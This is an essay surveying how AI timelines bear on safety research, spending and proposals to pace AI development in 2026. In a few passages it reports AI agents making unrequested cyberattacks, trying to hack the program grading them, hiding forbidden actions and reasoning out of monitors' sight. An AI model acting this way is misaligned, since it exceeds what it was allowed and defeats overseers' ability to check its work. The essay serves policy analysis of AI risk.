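Writing for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Toby Ord asked in 2014 when an hour of work against existential risk does the most good. One reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagined a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then discovers that another risk mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. If she had started later, she could have chosen better.

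Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. One is what Ord called course setting, which means finding out whether a field is going in the wrong direction and, if so, redirecting it. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organization more efficient, brings benefits in all the years that follow. Growth can bring even greater benefits. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of later work, because some recruits go on to recruit others. He warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse.

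Serial depth is also a reason to start early, but Ord was less certain of it than of the other effects. Based on examples from business, he thought a head start of a couple of years might be enough, which is far less than the 25-year chains of research in the essay on differential technological development.

Ord guessed that direct research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He wanted people to spend the next decade mostly building up the field and to leave more direct research until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing.

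This advice assumed a long wait. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years.

A shorter wait reduces the return on growth most. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, which is close to Ord's hundredfold return, but only 6 times as large in ten years and 1.7 times as large in three. Nearsightedness also matters less, because a researcher who expects dangerous AI in 2027 can experiment on its immediate predecessors. Course setting is still valuable, since a team with two years left would lose half its time by spending a year on the wrong problem, but the team has to decide quickly. If a chain of research steps would take about as long as the time left, researchers have to start at once.

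Ord's account of the separate effects therefore still holds, but if little time remains, it favors direct research now. His timetable also favors this, because the decade he wanted people to spend building up the field ended in 2024. His original advice still applies to late arrival dates, which most forecasters have not ruled out.

### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more effort

Ord's essay mostly treated AI's arrival date as known. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the 2013 debate about growth, considered an uncertain date in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He argued that early dates deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify, because only the people already in a position to help can do so if AI comes soon. If it comes late, many others will have decades to make it safe.

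The argument relies on diminishing returns. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Suppose it could need anything from a hundred researcher-years to a million, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. Each tenfold increase in total effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so the chance rises with the logarithm of the effort. For work that helps in only one scenario,

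value of one more unit of work = constant × probability of the scenario ÷ total effort it will receive.

Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving early, after 3,000 researcher-years of relevant work, and a 50 percent chance of arriving late, after 30,000. Since 0.3 ÷ 3,000 is six times 0.5 ÷ 30,000, a researcher-year aimed at the early scenario is worth six times as much as one aimed at the late scenario. An extra 300 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point if AI came early, but only about a tenth of a point if it came late.

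The total in the formula includes work that people will do in the future. Early researchers don't get extra credit for solving the easy problems, because somebody else would probably have solved those later. Their advantage comes from the scenarios in which nobody else will have time to solve these problems.

Cotton-Barratt also allowed for nearsightedness, since people have a better idea of what will be useful soon. He defined "soon" as the next 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that the later scenario would receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. But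 the estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and with the lowest, work on the later scenario would be about twice as valuable.

He counted any date up to 2035 as "soon," which includes most of the dates that forecasters now argue about. The early scenario has become much more likely since he wrote, but it also gets much more attention.

### What would reverse the result

Changing one number at a time in the sixfold example shows when early and late work would be equally valuable.

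| What changes | In the example | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival | 30% | 5% |
| Total work before an early arrival | 3,000 researcher-years | 18,000 |
| Total work before a late arrival | 30,000 researcher-years | 5,000 |
| Later researcher-years gained from each one spent on growth now | 1 | 6 |

AI could do the equivalent of 15,000 researcher-years of safety work shortly before an early arrival, raising the total to 18,000. It could presumably do more before a late arrival, so some of the early scenario's advantage might remain. The total before a late arrival could fall to 5,000 researcher-years if people lost interest in safety after a predicted date passed without trouble.

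The last row is the case for building up the field first. At 20 percent growth a year, effort increases sixfold in just under ten years. Cotton-Barratt made a second model for this case, in which adding 1 percent to all the work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on. An extra unit of work therefore achieves more on the problem that people have worked on less. His colleagues' median estimate was three times as much past work on the later scenario as on the early one. Work on the later scenario was still about 50 percent more valuable in this model, because they thought that scenario was much more likely. Cotton-Barratt intended the two models to err in opposite directions. He concluded that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, with a weak preference for putting more into early scenarios.

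Returns might also not be logarithmic. If making AI safe takes at least 10,000 researcher-years, adding 300 to a total of 3,000 achieves nothing, and researchers should aim at the late scenario even if they think it less likely. They should also do so if the research requires a sequence of steps that would take too long to complete in the early scenario.

Many projects help in both scenarios, and the total value of such a project is the sum of its values in each. With the numbers in the example, a flexible project beats one designed only for early arrival if it is at least 86 percent as effective in each scenario as a project specialized for that scenario.

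The research group Forethought raised a different objection in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future without one would go well, and how well it would go may depend on when AI arrives. Two of the group's researchers estimated how the risks of extreme concentration of power, war, engineered diseases and bad values vary with the arrival date. Both thought the future would be most valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035. One estimated that this future would be 29 percent more valuable than one with a 2027 arrival, and the other estimated 54 percent. They worried that a small group might seize power if AI came suddenly in 2027, and that authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045.

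Even after the larger correction, early work is almost four times as valuable in the example. The researchers had little confidence in their numbers and said they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

Their advice for different people is more useful. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably aim at early dates, when there would be no time to train anyone else. Funders should probably aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. With more time, funders might also be able to hire large amounts of AI labor. Writing detailed plans that use existing techniques makes most sense for an early date, while outreach to high school students or support for early-career politicians makes sense only for a late one.

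### How fast to spend a safety budget

Donors can let their money grow, but if they wait too long they may still be holding it when the deadline passes. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast they should spend it. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI development and savings. With their usual inputs, the main equations are roughly

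yearly change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

yearly change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − research that goes out of date.

Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research, because the exponent is 0.3, so spending everything at once is wasteful. Influence has an even lower exponent, and half of it disappears in under three years, for example because other companies overtake those the funder influences.

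Research and influence together make the world better prepared. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes

the sum over all years of (chance that AI arrives that year × chance of success if it does × discount).

The discount is 2 percent a year and accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were approximately as follows.

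| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Donors were spending at most 3 percent a year at the time, less than any figure in the table. An earlier arrival date always calls for faster spending, but the effect of the difficulty of safety work depends on the date. If safety is hard, the funder spends quickly when AI is near, to get as far up the curve as possible, but saves when AI is further away, for a better chance of reaching the steep part later.

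Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improved the discounted chance of success by 39 percent, in relative terms, when safety was of medium difficulty and the median date was 2030. When safety was hard and the date was 2050, the improvement was less than 2 percent.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook chose some of them after five minutes' thought. It leaves out safety research that other people pay for and assumes that spending can't change the arrival date. It also assumes a budget of about $4 billion, based on an estimate of donors' wealth. More than half of that wealth belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In the model, cutting the budget to a tenth reduces the discounted chance of success from about 32 percent to 9 percent. Donors who save therefore risk a sudden loss that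 the model's steady interest rate doesn't account for.

Some other models are too coarse for a near deadline. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors decide only once a decade how much to spend, so dangerous AI could arrive before their second decision. The model uses decades because yearly decisions would involve too many variables for the software to handle.

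In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), Cook then calculated how much correcting a mistaken date would raise the chance of success. He compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. If a funder who was almost certain of the later forecast became almost certain of the earlier one and changed the spending to match, the chance of success would rise by 40 percent in relative terms. The opposite change would raise it by 20 percent. When he assumed that safety was hard, the largest gains went to funders who had been wrongly confident in the early date.

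Smaller changes in belief, such as moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the earlier forecast, had very little effect on how well the spending worked. These results suggest that a funder should care much more about avoiding false certainty than about getting the probability exactly right.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which argued that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than take sides between short and long timelines. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

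He gave two main reasons for a wide distribution. The first is that well-informed people disagree, so someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that many equally capable people are wrong, including some who know relevant things from other fields. The second is that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

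Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. People who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't justify picking the date one likes best. Ord compared a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it probably won't clear until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

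Ord recommended hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone warrants because people are least prepared for them. He thought governments, universities and civil society hedged too little. He suspected that people already working on AI risk had gone past hedging and were betting on an early date, though he wasn't sure because it is hard to know everything they are doing. Betting, unlike hedging, may leave people without useful projects under way if AI comes late.

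Cotton-Barratt's formula supports a hedge even with Ord's dates. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 percent. If technical safety research keeps growing at its recent rate, it will produce about 5,000 researcher-years of work in five years and 28,000 in twelve, by roughly 2038. Dividing 0.2 by 5,000 gives more than twice as much as dividing 0.5, the chance of arrival after 2038, by 28,000. Work aimed at the next five years is therefore worth at least twice as much per unit as work aimed at that later period. An unusually good slow project could still make up for the difference.

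Ord listed many slow projects, such as founding a research field, building an organization, completing a doctorate or rising through a government department. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to donate much more to charity, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AI might arrive before the book had any effect. He now counts it among the best things he has done, because many people working on the largest risks have told him it inspired them to start.

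A new book would take about five years to have an effect. If there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Ord acknowledged that early work is also more valuable because it is neglected, and that this is sometimes the larger effect. But people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time once they account for timelines.

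If AI arrived late, the world would also be different. By 2035, other companies might lead in AI, China might be making its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. Ord therefore advised people planning for late dates to rely less on the details of today's world and to be less willing to compromise their values to appeal to those now in charge.

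His conclusion about books depends on the 20 percent, and he wrote the essay more than seven months before METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who now sees an 80 percent chance of transformative AI within five years would count only a fifth of the book's value, so writing it makes sense only if they expect it to do more than five times as much good as work that helps immediately. Someone who gives the two probabilities equal weight would count half.

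Several forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction after METR's report, which weakens Ord's argument from disagreement. But some of them changed their forecasts by years in response to a single report, so their next forecasts could easily be very different again.

### Plans that work in either case

After the November forecasts, Mowshowitz set two conditions for a good plan. It must not assume that people have more time than 2027 allows. It also must not assume that everything will be decided in 2027, with nothing to fall back on if events take longer. The first condition is very hard to meet, and Mowshowitz had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

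Few projects can meet both conditions. A book would come too late for 2027, and a team that wears itself out in a one-year sprint would be too exhausted to contribute in 2030. The conditions are more useful for judging the whole field, which can train doctoral students while building monitors that companies can install next month. But nobody manages the field, so if every team has good reasons to work on the near term, there may be no one working on the long term.

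This may be happening in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the field as facing something like a deadline, and hoped that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team mostly tried to do this by breaking models into understandable parts and working out how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

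Lindsey's reasons concern current problems more than a forecast. Developers look for misbehavior partly by reading models' written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These problems would be good reasons to change course even for someone who didn't expect dangerous AI until 2045.

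The old approach had also had problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how, in 2023, researchers discovered that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons and hoped to map them all. Over the next two years, methods that had worked on simplified AIs failed on real language models, and different teams produced different maps of the same AI. A combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text unrelated to religion. Google DeepMind's team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Newer tools looked more promising, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns a model's internal activity into text.

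The change at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that its researchers expect an early deadline, but it still affects how well prepared the field is for different dates. Monitors for today's models could help if 2027 is decisive. They might be much less useful later, since Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. Fully understanding neural networks might take many years and would be most useful if AI came late. Now that teams at two leading companies have turned away from that goal, donors who expect a late arrival have more reason to fund it elsewhere, provided they think it can succeed.

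### The costs of planning for a single year

People who name a year for AI's arrival can lose credibility if the year passes without it. Academics may mean the year as the median of their forecast, but Ord observed that most people take it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a community that seemed confident of an early arrival might look silly if AI did not arrive by then, and find it harder to get attention for later dates.

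Forecasters also do harm if they hide a 30 percent chance of arrival within two years to protect their reputations, because nobody will prepare for it. Cotton-Barratt thought that fear of embarrassment probably led people to neglect early dates, since few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. Forecasters can publish their whole distribution, as Kokotajlo does, but journalists may still report only one year from it.

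Planning for a single early year can also leave long projects short of people and money. In 2026, a moderator reposted Ord's 2014 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the movement should have spent more of the years since then building funding, influence and membership. One reader replied that people had repeatedly taken talent and resources away from organizations that were good at producing growth. Urgent work can train people too, and Forethought expects that researchers who prepare for an early date could move to other problems if it passes. But some projects would take years, such as building a strong AI safety community in China. That community would matter most if AI came late, when Chinese companies are more likely to be in the lead, so some of the work to build it has to start before the early dates have passed.

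Urgency can also lead companies to race, because a company that expects somebody to build the decisive system next year has a reason to build it first and skip safety checks that take months. Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and to pressure competitors to adopt them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that this leads other companies to race too.

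Expecting AI early doesn't have to make people hurry; Lifland and his colleagues concluded from their forecast that AI companies urgently needed to pause or slow down. A company that accepted Ord's distribution would have less reason to rush for a lead of a few months, but would still have to prepare for the one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

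## Slowing AI development to gain time

The proposals of 2026 would deliberately slow AI research while letting the rest of the economy, including safety research, continue. Many supporters call this pacing, meaning that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. If it works, each month of delay gives safety researchers another month to think, run experiments on existing models and persuade companies to use their findings. A recession or a chip shortage might also delay dangerous AI, but nobody chooses when it happens or which work it affects.

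### From a measure to time gained

A measure usually gains less time than it lasts. As a first approximation,

time gained = length of the measure × (1 − pace during it ÷ normal pace) − time won back afterwards.

If AI companies agreed to work at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress in that time, so dangerous AI would come six months later. But if they saved up ideas during the year and used them as soon as the agreement ended, they might make up four of those months, and safety researchers would gain only two.

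A rule gains time only if it slows whatever is limiting progress. The time gained is also harder to calculate once AI does part of the research, because a company that starts using a new model later will also build its successor later.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, so the delay would be ten years.

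Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, relies on a deal between the United States and China. Each country puts nearly all its AI chips in data centers called whitesites, where the other country's auditors can see what the chips are doing and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to whitesites too. Each government could then be confident that it was watching at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips. The post predicts that a secret project using the remaining chips would fall far behind.

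AI research continues under the deal, but in the open and slowly enough for alignment research to stay ahead. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at TED-AI, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that this is a proposal and not a prediction. The team behind the plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

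*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a stricter deal, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. The deal would halt progress towards superintelligence but let people keep using present-day AI. Governments would limit the number of operations in a training run, track chips to enforce the limit, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban matters because somebody might find an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which chip inspectors couldn't stop. One reader of Plan A wanted to also restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

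### The employees' letter

In the same month, employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports more than 1,300 signatures, from every frontier company in the country. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* for starting early because, without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

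Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims in the letter, namely that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. They warn that slowing AI could hold back cures for diseases and other large benefits. But they support preparing for a slowdown, as long as governments choose measures that would have few downsides if the danger turns out to be exaggerated.

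### Amodei's two essays

Then, in September 2026, the head of a leading AI company proposed slowing down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. They had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

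He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. When people first called for a pause, in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can act coherently and deceive people, so researchers can learn from them. This argument applies to experimental research, but for theoretical work that requires a long chain of steps, an extra year in 2023 would have been worth as much as one now.

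Amodei's plan has three steps: each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook."

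At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

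Amodei also announced voluntary measures at Anthropic, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research.

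He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will do a great deal of good, and companies can build it safely.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

A day later, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

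Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, from November to January, but it keeps most of the progress it would have made in that time, mainly because the research behind the run continues. Its researchers can still test ideas on small models and improve existing models through further training. They then use what they find in the January run, so the resulting model is better than the one they would have started in November.

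What the company loses is the new model's help with research. That model would have started work six weeks sooner, and researchers have to use the older one in the meantime. If the new model makes research faster by a fraction *u*, then roughly

delay = 42 days × *u* ÷ (1 + *u*).

The delay is two days if *u* is 5 percent and three days if it is 8 percent. Lifland's figure is therefore consistent with the next model speeding up research only slightly more than improved versions of the old one. A model that made research 50 percent faster would raise the delay to 14 days. The delay would be the full 42 days only if research with the old model contributed no progress, or if Anthropic had stopped all its capabilities research.

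This formula is much simpler than the group's simulation, which follows the effects through later generations of models. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. But if another company builds dangerous AI first, a delay at Anthropic may not change the date.

A figure of two or three days understates what Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wanted the time mainly for security and alignment. If better security prevents a theft, it also keeps a less careful developer from catching up overnight. But a company that delays can lose a good part of its commercial lead while the world gains almost no time.

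### Why a waiting period gains more

A waiting period before each new model is used in AI research gains more time than a one-time delay because it recurs with every generation. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence (ASI) using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so its results are not independent of Lifland's.

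| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

A small example shows why the delay can be longer than the wait. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model in use, and that without a wait this ability doubles every 120 days. With a wait of *w* days, research always depends on a model from *w* days earlier, and the growth rate falls from *r*₀ to the *r* that satisfies

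*r* = *r*₀ × e^(−*r* × *w*).

A 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 157 days, and a 14-day wait lengthens it to about 129. After three doublings, the total delay is about 110 days for the 60-day wait and about 28 days for the 14-day wait.

Lifland generously assumed that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests closing this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. Small steps would then add up until they triggered the rule.

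Two extra months can matter to a project that is nearly finished. In the earlier example where AI made both kinds of research 1.7 times as fast, safety researchers finished 1.3 months late because adoption still took six months. If a waiting period postponed the deadline by two months, they would finish about three weeks early, as long as they could use the new models themselves. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work for this reason.

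But 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he wants. Each day of waiting gains about two days at first, and each further day gains less, so gaining a full year would require a wait of at least six months. The agency in Amodei's proposal could presumably impose a wait that long, but companies would then be doing their research with models half a year out of date, a much larger sacrifice than he initially asks for.

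### What piles up during a slowdown

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November. Companies would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text, until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures the same thing. He considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

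Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this gap could be serious. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to reach an SAR through later training alone. Companies could also cheat the perplexity limit. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter.

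Their main concern is overhang, meaning progress that accumulates while a limit is in force and that companies can use all at once when it ends. If companies may not train better models but keep discovering better algorithms, a company that breaks the agreement can use those discoveries to return close to the old trend. Anyone who steals the discoveries can use them too. Other measures also create overhang. Companies that have to take chips away from capabilities research can move them back later, and companies that have to wait before using a new model already own a more capable model than the one in use.

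Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra serial time. Governments might also lift the limit gradually or leave it in place.

Suppose that dangerous AI is 24 months away and a limit freezes models for 12 months. If companies can recover half of the progress they missed as soon as the freeze ends, dangerous AI arrives after 30 months. Theoretical and experimental safety researchers both gain six months, but the experimental researchers spend all of that extra time with today's models, which then jump six months ahead in one step. Failures that would have appeared one at a time may appear together. If companies recovered all the missed progress, nobody would gain any time, and the jump would be twice as large.

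An overhang is therefore a reason to choose the measure carefully. annawang would restrict how companies use a new model but let them continue training it, because delaying training lets unused algorithms build up and encourages companies to pull out fewer versions for testing. Lifland and colleagues prefer to cap the compute for AI research, which also slows the discovery of new algorithms but leaves spare chips.

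### Whether China would take the lead

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies might overtake them, and the slowdown would then affect who builds dangerous AI more than when it is built. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies are less likely to overtake American ones than people think, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

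It estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. The second figure starts from the top American companies' compute, which is about 16 times that of their Chinese rivals and, on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Chinese companies also benefit from stolen secrets, published research and training data that gets much cheaper a few months after it first goes on sale.

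If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. The delay would give outsiders more time to test each model before release, but it wouldn't slow the approach of dangerous AI, because the American companies could keep improving their models internally.

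Cutting American compute slows research and uses up part of the American lead. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens that lead by a little over three months. The loss is this small because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one.

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI dates models by public release, which leaves out the time American companies hold their best models before releasing them. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this. The benefit from distillation could also shrink. Anthropic has early evidence that its new defenses cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection in coding, because users can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs.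 Coding is where Chinese companies are closest to the leaders, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

A lead of 6 to 14 months limits how long the United States can slow down alone. It may be enough for Amodei's extra year, especially if the United States takes the other steps he wants. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorized distillation. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and therefore an international deal. He would have the United States pause immediately to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume work as slowly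 as they could without losing.

### Who would enforce it

Any law that can stop a training run gives somebody a great deal of power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. If only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies would also be able to write them and keep competitors out.

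Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests. Amodei's answer to the charge that the rules favor incumbents is weaker. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and injured people to remain free to sue, which would restrain Anthropic but do little for a startup that can't afford lawyers.

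Plan A needs more intrusive inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments would regulate AI chips and leave ordinary computers alone. Consumer hardware would matter only if someone bought something like 5 to 10 percent of all that was made in 2026, and nobody could buy that much unnoticed. The essay accepts that this might change if AI makes the economy grow quickly. If consumer hardware production seemed on course to double, governments might have to cap it, redesign the chips so that people couldn't train AI on them, or both.

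Others doubt that the United States could carry out such a plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. So even a frightened president can't simply order ten years of inspections. The AI Futures Project has written that the American government could already require domestic companies to pace their work, and could set this up quickly. Both may be right, since a domestic rule is far easier to put in place than a treaty in which two rivals inspect each other.

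### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know it had paused, since nobody else saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the author believes Anthropic did move something. But the company alone decides when it has done enough to resume, and it also decides which work counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

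Embedded evaluators could answer part of this if they see enough. Mowshowitz thinks companies have not given them the same access as employees, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

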